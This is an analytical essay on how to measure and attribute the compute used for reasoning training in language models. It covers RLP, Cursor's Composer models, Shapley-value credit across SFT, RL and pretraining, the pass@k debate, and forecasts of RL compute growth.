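| Training so far | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
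|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| SFT on instructions | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| SFT, then RL on text | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| SFT, then RL on problems with checkable answers | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| SFT, then both kinds of RL | 29.9% | 29.0% |

RL on text did almost as well as RL on problems, and doing both added only about two points. The model seems to learn much the same thing from both, although the curated questions in the text may explain part of the similarity. The largest gain came from the SFT, which was meant to teach instruction-following. Some of that gain must come from the model learning to answer in the expected form, but counting reasoning compute by the purpose of each training stage would leave out the SFT entirely.

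### Reinforcement learning inside pretraining

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, moved RL to the end of pretraining itself. They objected that RPT started from a model that could already reason, which made it unclear whether the method helps base models. In RLP, the model generates a thought before predicting a token, and the reward measures how much the thought helped:

reward = log p(next token, given the text and the thought) − log p̄(next token, given the text alone)

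Here p is the probability that the current model gives to the actual next token after generating a thought, and p̄ is the probability that a slowly updated average of its recent versions gives to the same token without a thought. If the thought raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the thought lowers the probability, the reward is negative. RLP therefore needs no judge or exact match, and it can reward a thought that helps only a little.

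In one comparison, training on 170 million tokens of text with RLP took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, even though only one randomly chosen token per document earned a reward. An outsider who estimated the RLP compute at 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text would get a total 35 times too low.

At equal compute and on the same reasoning-heavy data, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science tests with RLP and 38.0% with ordinary training. With RLP on general web pages, it averaged 42.1%, so the training method mattered more here than the text. A rule based on the kind of data would count the 43.4% run as reasoning compute and leave out the 42.1% run, even though their scores were close.

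| Training | Counts by stage name? | By objective? | By data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions in mid-training | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Worked solutions in SFT | Yes | No | Yes |
| RPT on competition mathematics | Not if the name is taken literally | Yes | Yes |
| RLP on general web pages | No | Yes | No |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also put their models through SFT and RL after RLP, and describe the gains from RLP as compounding. Scores kept rising, but the lead over the base model shrank. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, RLP was 5.7 points ahead before post-training and 3.2 points ahead after it. On a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. The later stages would apparently have produced much of RLP's gain anyway, which is a reason to count RLP with post-training regardless of its developer's label.

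RL can work very early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints along the way, then trained copies of each checkpoint with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed on some random seeds, and the 18% comes from the runs that worked. RL was also less effective on competition problems. Shen and colleagues found only limited gains in chess from starting RL on weakly pretrained models, and suggest alternating between pretraining and RL.

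Bansal and colleagues merged SFT and RL by averaging, in each update, an adjustment towards a written solution with one based on rollouts. Of the methods that used one written solution per problem, this one gave the model the best chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts. A developer who trains this way has no separate SFT and RL stages to report. The developer can still count the operations separately, at 6 FLOP per parameter for each solution token and 8 for each rollout token, but only by logging both token counts.

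*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses RL to make a model safer, more factual and better at writing, so counting all RL as reasoning training would be wrong here. A finished model from an earlier round rewrites the continuations of pretraining documents. It then judges the originals, its own rewrites and the new model's rollouts, and the new model learns from these judgements by RL. The earlier model's post-training comes before the new model's pretraining, and the compute used for that post-training could count towards either model.

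*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses "pre-train" and "post-train" to distinguish two probabilities rather than two periods of training. "Post-train space" refers to the probability of an answer given a question, and "pre-train space" to the probability of the answer alone. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes, according to its subtitle, a fully synthetic recipe with a single stage, so its compute could not be divided by stage name.

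### The Composer models

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer models from existing base models. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model. The new model's post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

If nearly all of that post-training was RL, the RL for Composer 1 must already have used at least about 5% of the pretraining compute. Cursor doesn't give either amount or say whether it compared FLOP or GPU-hours. The ratio could differ a lot between the two units, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining.

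For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with 32 billion active parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) divides the further training into continued pretraining and RL. Continued pretraining had three phases: a long one on a mix of mostly code, a shorter one on longer texts, and a short one of SFT on programming tasks. Most developers would call the SFT phase post-training. The RL-plus-SFT count includes that phase but not the other two phases of continued pretraining.

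The continued pretraining is also hard to classify by purpose. Cursor wanted it both to improve the model's knowledge of code and to prepare the model for RL. In a smaller experiment, Cursor found that lower prediction error before RL was associated with higher rewards afterward. On CursorBench, the company's own set of programming tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The report gives no compute figures for either stage, so we can't tell how the compute was divided between continued pretraining on code and RL.

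Composer 2.5 started again from the same version of Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that the model followed the same recipe and that the additional training data are undisclosed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the training included continued pretraining as well as RL. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, is the source of the often-quoted figure that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". A chart on the page lists Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Composer's own training separately, which implies that the other 15% is Moonshot's.

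### What the 85% contains

A reader could easily take 85% as the share of RL. It is the share of RL only if continued pretraining and SFT took almost no compute. Suppose the total is 100 units, of which Moonshot used 15 and Cursor 85. The more of the 85 went into continued pretraining and SFT, the less is left for RL:

| Continued pretraining and SFT | RL | RL ÷ all other training |
|---|---|---|
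| 0 | 85 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 75 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 25 | 0.3 |

The figure is 85% in every row if continued pretraining on code counts as reasoning training, but it ranges from 85% down to 25% if that stage counts as pretraining. In the second case, the ratio in the last column varies by a factor of 17.

The lower rows are unlikely if Cursor measured FLOP. Composer 2.5 has as many active parameters as Kimi K2.5, so a token of continued pretraining takes as much compute as a token of the original pretraining. If Moonshot's 15 units were mostly pretraining, 35 units of continued pretraining would take more than twice as many tokens as Moonshot used, and 60 units four times as many. Cursor would have had trouble finding that much good code. RL therefore probably made up more than half of the total.

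The conclusion is weaker if the 85% refers to GPU-hours rather than FLOP. In the row with 10 units of continued pretraining and 75 of RL, RL accounts for 75% of GPU-hours. If chips run at a third of the utilisation in RL that they reach in the other training, those 75 units are equivalent to only 25 in FLOP. That equals all the other training combined, so RL's share of FLOP is 50%.

The figures for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.5 also aren't comparable enough to show a trend. For Composer 1.5, the company compared post-training with the base model's pretraining, which implies a share of more than 50%. The 85% for Composer 2.5 is for a different base model and includes continued pretraining, which the Composer 1.5 announcement doesn't mention. If continued pretraining made up 10 of those 85 percentage points, the comparable share would be 75%.

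Some of the compute behind Composer 2.5 may not be in the 85%. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to put it back. The agent's work uses compute but produces problems rather than traces, so even the count that includes trace generation doesn't clearly include it. Composer models also practise in environments that run on ordinary processors, with hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster for Composer 2, and FLOP totals leave out this computation.

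Cursor also trains Composer on real use. It serves a version of the model to customers, treats their reactions as rewards, and releases an improved version several times a day. RL of this kind has no definite last step. Customers would have received the same answers even if nobody had trained on them, so one could reasonably count only the 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the updates as training compute, and treat the 2 for generation as compute for running the service.

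### When another company trained the base model

Cursor's share of the compute is 85% and Moonshot's is 15%, but this split between companies need not match a split between kinds of training. Kimi K2.5 could already work as a programming agent before Cursor changed it. In Cursor's tests, it solved 65.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software problems, compared with 73.7% for Composer 2. Moonshot must have done a good deal of post-training to reach that score. If Cursor started from the post-trained version, some of Moonshot's 15% is reasoning training too.

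The case for counting Moonshot's RL is stronger than the case for counting a teacher's, because Composer would start from the parameters that this RL had adjusted. A student learns only from text or probabilities that its teacher produces. An RL-only count for the finished model should then include RL by both companies, but an RL-only count for Cursor's spending should include only Cursor's.

The share also depends on how much compute Moonshot used, which Cursor had to know or estimate to say that its own training made up 85% of the total. If the true amount were twice the figure Cursor used, Cursor's share would be 85 ÷ 115, or 74%. Moonshot's compute is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know how Cursor uses its chips, and for that purpose additional training makes up all of the model's compute. Adding up the totals of several companies that build on Kimi K2.5 would count Moonshot's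 compute once for each company.

Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If additional training and RL stayed at 85 units while the total rose from 100 to 1,000, their share would fall from 85% to 8.5%. To keep that share at 85%, the two companies would have to increase them tenfold as well.

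## Whether the gain can be divided among stages

Composer's 85%, like every other figure so far, depends on which stages we call reasoning training. We could try to avoid that choice by defining reasoning compute as the compute that produced the model's ability to reason. Each stage would then count to the extent that it improved reasoning, whatever its developer called it. This works only if we can tell how much of the improvement came from each stage.

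### The order of counting

Suppose a base model solves 10% of the problems on a test. It solves 40% after SFT alone, 30% after RL alone, and 70% after SFT followed by RL.

Together the two stages add 60 points. RL adds 20 points to the base model, but 30 to the model that has already had SFT. SFT adds 30 points if we count it first and 40 if we count it second. Crediting each stage with what it achieves alone accounts for only 50 of the 60 points, while crediting each with what the model would lose without it gives 70. The mismatch comes from 10 points that the model gains only if it has had both stages. Statisticians call this an interaction, and better measurement can't remove it, because the example assumes that we know all four scores exactly.

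An interaction like this is plausible because SFT can get the model to solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives RL more correct answers to reinforce.

The stages can also overlap. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Invented model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10% | 34.0% |
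| SFT | 40% | 47.3% |
| RL | 30% | 49.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 70% | 52.5% |
| RL, then SFT | not given | 37.4% |

For the real model, SFT alone added 13.3 points and RL alone added 15.4, but the two together added only 18.5, presumably because the model learned some of the same things from each. The result of using both also depended heavily on their order, since SFT after RL left the model 12 points worse than RL alone.

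The 52.5% may be too low, since Fu and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, which merges the two stages and scored 59.1%. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, some reported gains over SFT followed by RL came from bugs in the training software, and SFT followed by RL did best once researchers had fixed them. But it would have to score 62.7% for the gains from SFT and RL not to overlap at all, which is higher than even the merged method scored.

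### Reliability or new ability

The credit also depends on what we mean by reasoning ability. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts can solve it in some sense, but not reliably. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

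pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude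 that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. However, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning on its traces did better than its base model at every k.

If we measure ability by pass@256, SFT on a teacher's traces gets credit and RL gets none, or even negative credit. If we measure it by pass@1, both get credit. Pass@1 is closer to what users care about, since someone with 256 different answers usually can't tell which one is right, but pass@256 is closer to what people seem to mean when they ask where an ability came from.

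One objection to the test is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a lucky guess becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some traces by hand. On the hardest school mathematics questions that the models could answer, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 out of 25, and the RL model for 23. For the hardest AIME problems, the figures were five and four out of six. These checks cover too few problems to rule out that guessing explains much of the base models' lead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On that measure, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base at every k up to 1,024, though the result depends on how accurately the verifier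 judges the reasoning.

Another possibility is that the RL runs were too short. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL applied directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1024 rose, so the model was learning to solve problems it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. If this is typical, the first part of an RL run adds new ability and the rest adds reliability, so a definition that counts only new ability would have to include the first part of the run and exclude the rest.

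Smaller studies from 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Continuing RL for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau still raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper treats this as a modest gain in reasoning, though it could also be a gain in reliability. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with RL, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the RL model solved 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result. A difference of one problem is weak evidence about whether RL narrows a model's range, but it suggests that this run hadn't widened it much.

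Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a different result by adding a very small amount of SFT. A model learns nothing from RL on a problem if every rollout fails, so they looked for problems that a model could barely solve, or not quite solve, in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's traces for 20 such problems and then ran RL. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. With ordinary RL it fell by 0.5 on average, with results ranging from a rise of 24.5 points for one model on AIME 2025 to a fall of 18.2 for another on the MATH500 benchmark. The base models had failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, and the new models solved 226 of these. Since the total number of such failures fell only to 350, the new models must also have failed in 38 cases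 where the base models had succeeded.

Sixty traces take almost no compute, but RL without them did not improve average pass@256. We don't know how much of the gain came from the traces, because Cai and colleagues compared only the base model, ordinary RL and their full method, and didn't test SFT on the traces alone. Their full method also changed which problems RL trained on. To find suitable problems, they sampled up to 768 attempts per training problem in each round, and that compute doesn't clearly belong to either SFT or RL.

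### Unfamiliar tasks

The division also changes if the test differs from the training data. Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on tasks such as visual navigation and then changed the rules or the images. What the models learned through RL carried over to the changed tasks, while SFT mostly taught them the original rules, so SFT alone would get little credit on the changed tasks. But Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed SFT beforehand to make the format of the model's output stable, so SFT can be necessary for the result even when it achieves little alone.

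Later work suggests that the choice of SFT data explains part of this. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap in models that handle both images and text. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments on artificial tasks in which RL generalised well after SFT on individual skills, but poorly after SFT on whole reasoning traces. It adds that RL can't fully repair a model that SFT has badly overfitted. How much the same RL contributes therefore depends on the SFT data.

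### Controlling what the model has seen

Nobody knows exactly what is in the pretraining data of most models, so it is hard to tell whether RL taught a skill or only brought out one the model already had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems, each needing between 2 and 10 operations. They then ran RL on problems from one of several difficulty ranges and tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

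On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gain disappeared when the RL problems were much easier or much harder. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about their own experiments, because the usual mathematics benchmarks resemble what base models have already seen.

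Another experiment tested how much a model must see of a setting in pretraining for RL to work there. A setting is the story around the arithmetic, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of every difficulty in one setting, but only on two-operation problems in the other. RL then covered both settings equally. When the less familiar setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer to it. At 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations, and raised pass@128 by up to 60%.

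That 1% was 100 million tokens, or 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without it, RL achieved almost nothing in the unfamiliar setting, and the two-operation examples alone would presumably not have taught the model to solve long problems there. If we credit each part of training with what the model would lose without it, the 1% and the RL each get almost the whole gain.

Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with RL at equal compute. They counted each rollout token as 5/3 of a mid-training token, which matches the ratio of 10 FLOP per parameter for RL with a reference model to 6 for ordinary training. Mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest problems. The best split of the budget depended on the test. Spending about 20% on RL and the rest on mid-training worked best for problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, while spending 80% on RL worked better for the hardest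 ones.

These are tiny models solving artificial problems, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to larger ones. But the general point has some support from ordinary language models. Llama models usually respond to RL less well than Qwen models, but Zhang and colleagues cite work in which they did about as well after mid-training on reasoning data.

### How pretraining changes the RL curve

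Shen and colleagues used chess to study the same interaction over a wider range of compute. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on traces made of possible continuations, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted a formula for the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

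For a given number of pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score, and this amount is larger when there are more pretraining tokens. Suppose a tenfold increase adds 5 points after short pretraining and 8 after long pretraining. The extra 3 points require both the additional pretraining and the additional RL.

The term f is the predicted score at the reference amount of RL compute, which Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ FLOP, so it isn't pretraining's part of the score. A different reference would move points from one term to the other without changing any prediction. The formula also holds only while scores are well below their ceiling and for models trained in much the same way. Kaplan's figures include models with nearly equal pretraining loss and quite different capability.

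Shen and colleagues could also see what RL changed in chess, because they could calculate the model's probability for every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved for the larger models although pass@1 kept rising. A single RL run can apparently make a model more reliable on some problems, help it find new solutions to others and make it worse at still others.

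For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. At the best share, moving compute from one stage to the other would no longer help. That point depends on the gain from the last bit of compute in each stage rather than on the stage's total gain, so a 32% share doesn't mean that RL produced 32% of the final score.

The researchers repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model, running RL on 14 checkpoints pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Again, longer pretraining led to faster improvement during RL and higher scores after it.

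### Reasoning data in pretraining

In Shen and colleagues' chess study, the models saw no reasoning traces until SFT. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether SFT could make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One saw no reasoning data. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from, respectively, a small set of high-quality traces, a large and varied set of questions and answers, and both sets combined. All four then had SFT on the high-quality traces, and two went on to RL.

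| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0% | 37.3% | not tested |
| Large, varied set | 64.1% | 46.7% | not tested |
| Both sets | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

The tests differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column. Akter and colleagues say that the advantage of early reasoning data grows at every stage, but this is hard to judge because the tests change. The advantage clearly persisted, though. With twice as much SFT data, the model without reasoning data in pretraining reached 34.0%, still below the weakest of the other three models.

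Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT can't replace reasoning data in pretraining, but their experiment shows only that doubling the SFT data wasn't enough. The pretraining mix held about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, while SFT used 4.8 million examples. Even after doubling, the SFT examples would have needed to average about 21,000 tokens each to match the pretraining amount. We therefore don't know whether an equal amount of SFT data would have been enough.

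The last two rows of the table show a clear interaction. Adding the high-quality traces to the large set made no difference to scores right after pretraining but raised them by more than 4 points after SFT. Someone who tested the models before SFT would have given those traces no credit. The models saw the same traces again in SFT, so part of the effect may come from repetition.

Different kinds of data can interact even within a single stage. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations. Some examples stated single facts, while others showed chains of reasoning that used only some of the facts. The test required chains with facts that had never appeared in a chain during training. A mixture of the two kinds of examples did better than either alone. With longer chains,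 the best mixture generally contained more single facts, partly because long chains use up the training budget without covering all the facts. A rule that counts only reasoning traces as reasoning data would leave out the single facts, although the models needed them to reason well on this test.

### What averaging can settle

There is a standard way to divide a joint gain. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, averages each participant's contribution over every possible order of counting. In the invented example:

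- RL: (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points
- SFT: (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 points

These credits add up to 60, so none of the gain is missing or counted twice. Each stage gets half of the 10 points of interaction. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, stages that contribute equally get equal credit, a stage that never changes the score gets none, and if the scores from two tests are added together, each stage's credit for the combined score is the sum of its credits for the two tests.

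Those conditions determine the split for anyone who accepts them, but other splits are also reasonable. A developer who would have done SFT anyway and only had to decide about RL can sensibly credit RL with the full 30 points it added. Someone else might divide the interaction in proportion to what each stage achieves alone, which gives RL 24 points and SFT 36.

The Shapley value also requires a single score for each combination of stages. It averages over the orders in which stages are counted, but this doesn't account for the order of training. Fu and colleagues report two scores for SFT plus RL, depending on which came first. With the 52.5% for SFT followed by RL, the formula gives RL 10.3 points and SFT 8.2. With the 37.4% for the reverse order, it gives RL about 2.8 and SFT about 0.7.

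The credits also depend on which stages we include. So far pretraining has been the starting point and has received no credit. Suppose we include it, and assume that a model without pretraining would score 0% regardless of any SFT or RL. The total to divide is then 70 points.

| Stages sharing the credit | Pretraining | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | none | 35 | 25 |
| Pretraining, SFT and RL | 38.3 | 18.3 | 13.3 |

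RL's share of the gain falls from 42% to 19% when pretraining is included, although none of the scores change. Both calculations are defensible. Leaving pretraining out makes sense for a developer who already has a base model, but it is hard to justify when asking where the ability came from.

In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) used the Shapley value to divide the gain from RL among the things a model does rather than among training stages. Their models answer questions by searching Wikipedia. To do this, they reason, decide whether to search, write the search query and give the answer. The researchers tested all 16 ways of assigning these four tasks to the RL-trained model or the original model. For one model, RL raised accuracy from 15.8% to 45.2%, and they attributed 70% of that gain to reasoning.

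Even with every combination tested, the result depended on the scoring method. For another model, giving the answer got 38% of the credit when the answer had to match the reference exactly, but −5% with more lenient scoring, because RL had mainly taught the model to format its answers properly.

Chandradevan and colleagues could swap jobs between two finished models without new training, but dividing a gain among training stages would require a separately trained model for every combination of stages. With mid-training, SFT and RL, that means eight models from the same base, and each additional stage doubles the number. This is feasible for small models, but a developer is unlikely to do it for one of its largest.

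A developer who divided the gain among stages anyway would get each stage's share of the gain, which is different from its share of the compute. Suppose SFT in the invented example took 1 unit of compute and RL took 9. RL would then account for 90% of the compute but get 42% of the credit for the gain. If RL is near its ceiling, as in the second half of Khatri and colleagues' longest run, doubling its compute will barely change the score, so its credit will stay about the same while its share of the compute rises to 95%.

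Multiplying each stage's compute by its share of the credit wouldn't describe any training that took place. It would count 42% of RL's 9 units, but RL needed all 9 to produce its gain. The result would also be mostly pretraining compute. If model A's scores followed the invented example, pretraining would get 55% of the credit, and 55% of its 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about 2 × 10²⁴, almost five times A's total under the widest of the five counts.

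A developer deciding where to add compute doesn't need to divide the past gain among stages. They only need to know how much a little more SFT or a little more RL would raise the current model's score, and one additional run of each would give a fair idea.

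## How forecasts change with the boundary

A developer can test the effect of more RL directly, but people outside the company have to extrapolate from the few compute figures it publishes. The best-known such forecast is in Josh You's May 2025 essay for Epoch AI, which predicted that the compute used for reasoning training would soon catch up with that of the largest training runs, and that its growth would then slow. The predicted date depends on how much compute reasoning training used at the time and how fast that amount was growing. The choice of boundary affects the growth rate far more than it affects the date.

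### The May 2025 forecast

The growth rate came from a chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3. It plots the AIME scores of o1 and o3 during training against compute, and the finished o3 has ten times the compute of the finished o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Josh You interpreted it as reasoning compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores about 25%. If the axis showed total compute, a model with so little training would have solved hardly any AIME problems, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing.

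The chart's range also helps narrow down the boundary. If OpenAI had included a fixed amount of SFT compute, every point on o1's curve would contain it, so it couldn't exceed the compute at the first point, which is a ten-thousandth of o3's. If o3's reasoning training took 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the included SFT could have taken at most 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thirteenth of what Phi-4-reasoning's SFT took. So OpenAI probably plotted RL alone, unless o1 had hardly any SFT.

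OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and the essay assumes that reasoning compute grows tenfold every three to five months. The total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Josh You had no figure for the reasoning compute of either OpenAI model, so he used the early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1, and a January 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions. At the price of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs.

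The rest is arithmetic. If the largest runs use F FLOP, reasoning training uses R FLOP, and R grows tenfold every m months, then

months until convergence = log₁₀(F ÷ R) ÷ (1/m − 0.05)

The 0.05 is the monthly growth of the largest runs in powers of ten, which is about fourfold a year. Convergence here means that reasoning training has become most of the run, since it can't equal a total that includes it. The table below is an illustration, with F set to 10²⁶ FLOP.

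| Reasoning compute at the start (FLOP) | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² | 13 months | 19 months | 25 months |
| 10²³ | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 6 × 10²³ | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 10²⁴ | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |

The row for 6 × 10²³ uses the early R1 estimate. Counted from May 2025, convergence in that row falls between January and August 2026, roughly in line with the essay's "by 2026".

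Large errors in the estimate of starting compute shift the forecast by only months. With tenfold growth every four months, starting from 10²³ instead of 10²⁴ FLOP delays convergence by five months. If all the RL behind R1 took 2 × 10²² FLOP, the R1 estimate was too high by a factor of about 30, and correcting it moves convergence from about April to about November 2026. The shift could be smaller, since o3 may well have used much more compute than R1.

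The interval between the two models matters more. It is based on release dates, which may not be close to when training finished. OpenAI released a preview version of o1 in September 2024, seven months before o3. If it had finished training the version of o1 on the chart by then, tenfold growth took at least seven months rather than four, and convergence from 6 × 10²³ FLOP would take two years. One pair of models isn't enough to determine which interval is right.

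The growth rate of the largest runs hardly affects the forecast. If they grow threefold a year instead of fourfold, the time from 10²³ FLOP falls from 15 months to 14. A November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Spending isn't the same as the size of a training run, but it limits how fast reasoning training can grow once that training makes up most of the total.

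### Adding a constant

The growth rate is much more sensitive to the boundary. Suppose RL compute rises from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP in four months, while SFT, trace generation and mid-training together stay at 10²⁴ FLOP. RL compute alone grows by a factor of 10, but a count that includes all four grows by a factor of 1.8, from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If RL compute keeps growing tenfold every four months, it will reach about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 15 months. The constant 10²⁴ FLOP in the wider count will then be negligible, so both counts will catch up with the largest runs at practically the same time. A forecaster who extrapolated only the wider totals would wrongly predict that catching up takes 11 years, because those totals grow 1.8-fold every four months, only slightly faster than the largest runs.

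The result is similar if the added part grows. If mid-training starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows fourfold a year, the same rate as the largest runs, the wider count grows 2.4-fold in the first four months, and RL still overtakes mid-training soon afterwards. So it is safer to project each stage separately and add the results than to fit a growth rate to the sum.

These forecasts assume that RL keeps growing at its current pace, and the May 2025 essay lists reasons it might not. Developers could run out of suitable problems, and RL might not work well outside mathematics and programming. If problems ran short, a developer might also put more effort into SFT or mid-training. The RL-only count would then show a slowdown in reasoning training that the wider counts wouldn't.

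### What happened to the forecast

In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on RL as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that the model's RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) reproduces the chart. If Grok 4's pretraining was about as large as the training of Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its RL used well over the 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest runs in the table. If the chart's bars represent chip time, RL's share of the FLOP would be smaller, but even at a third of the pretraining, it would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

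That is much earlier than the forecast's own numbers imply. If reasoning compute started at the early R1 estimate in May 2025 and grew tenfold every four months, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by July. Either xAI started from a much higher level or it scaled much faster than OpenAI did between o1 and o3.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the total compute for developing it, including experiments, was probably higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. More post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required experiments, data and time that OpenAI didn't have when Anthropic's models were ahead of its own in programming.

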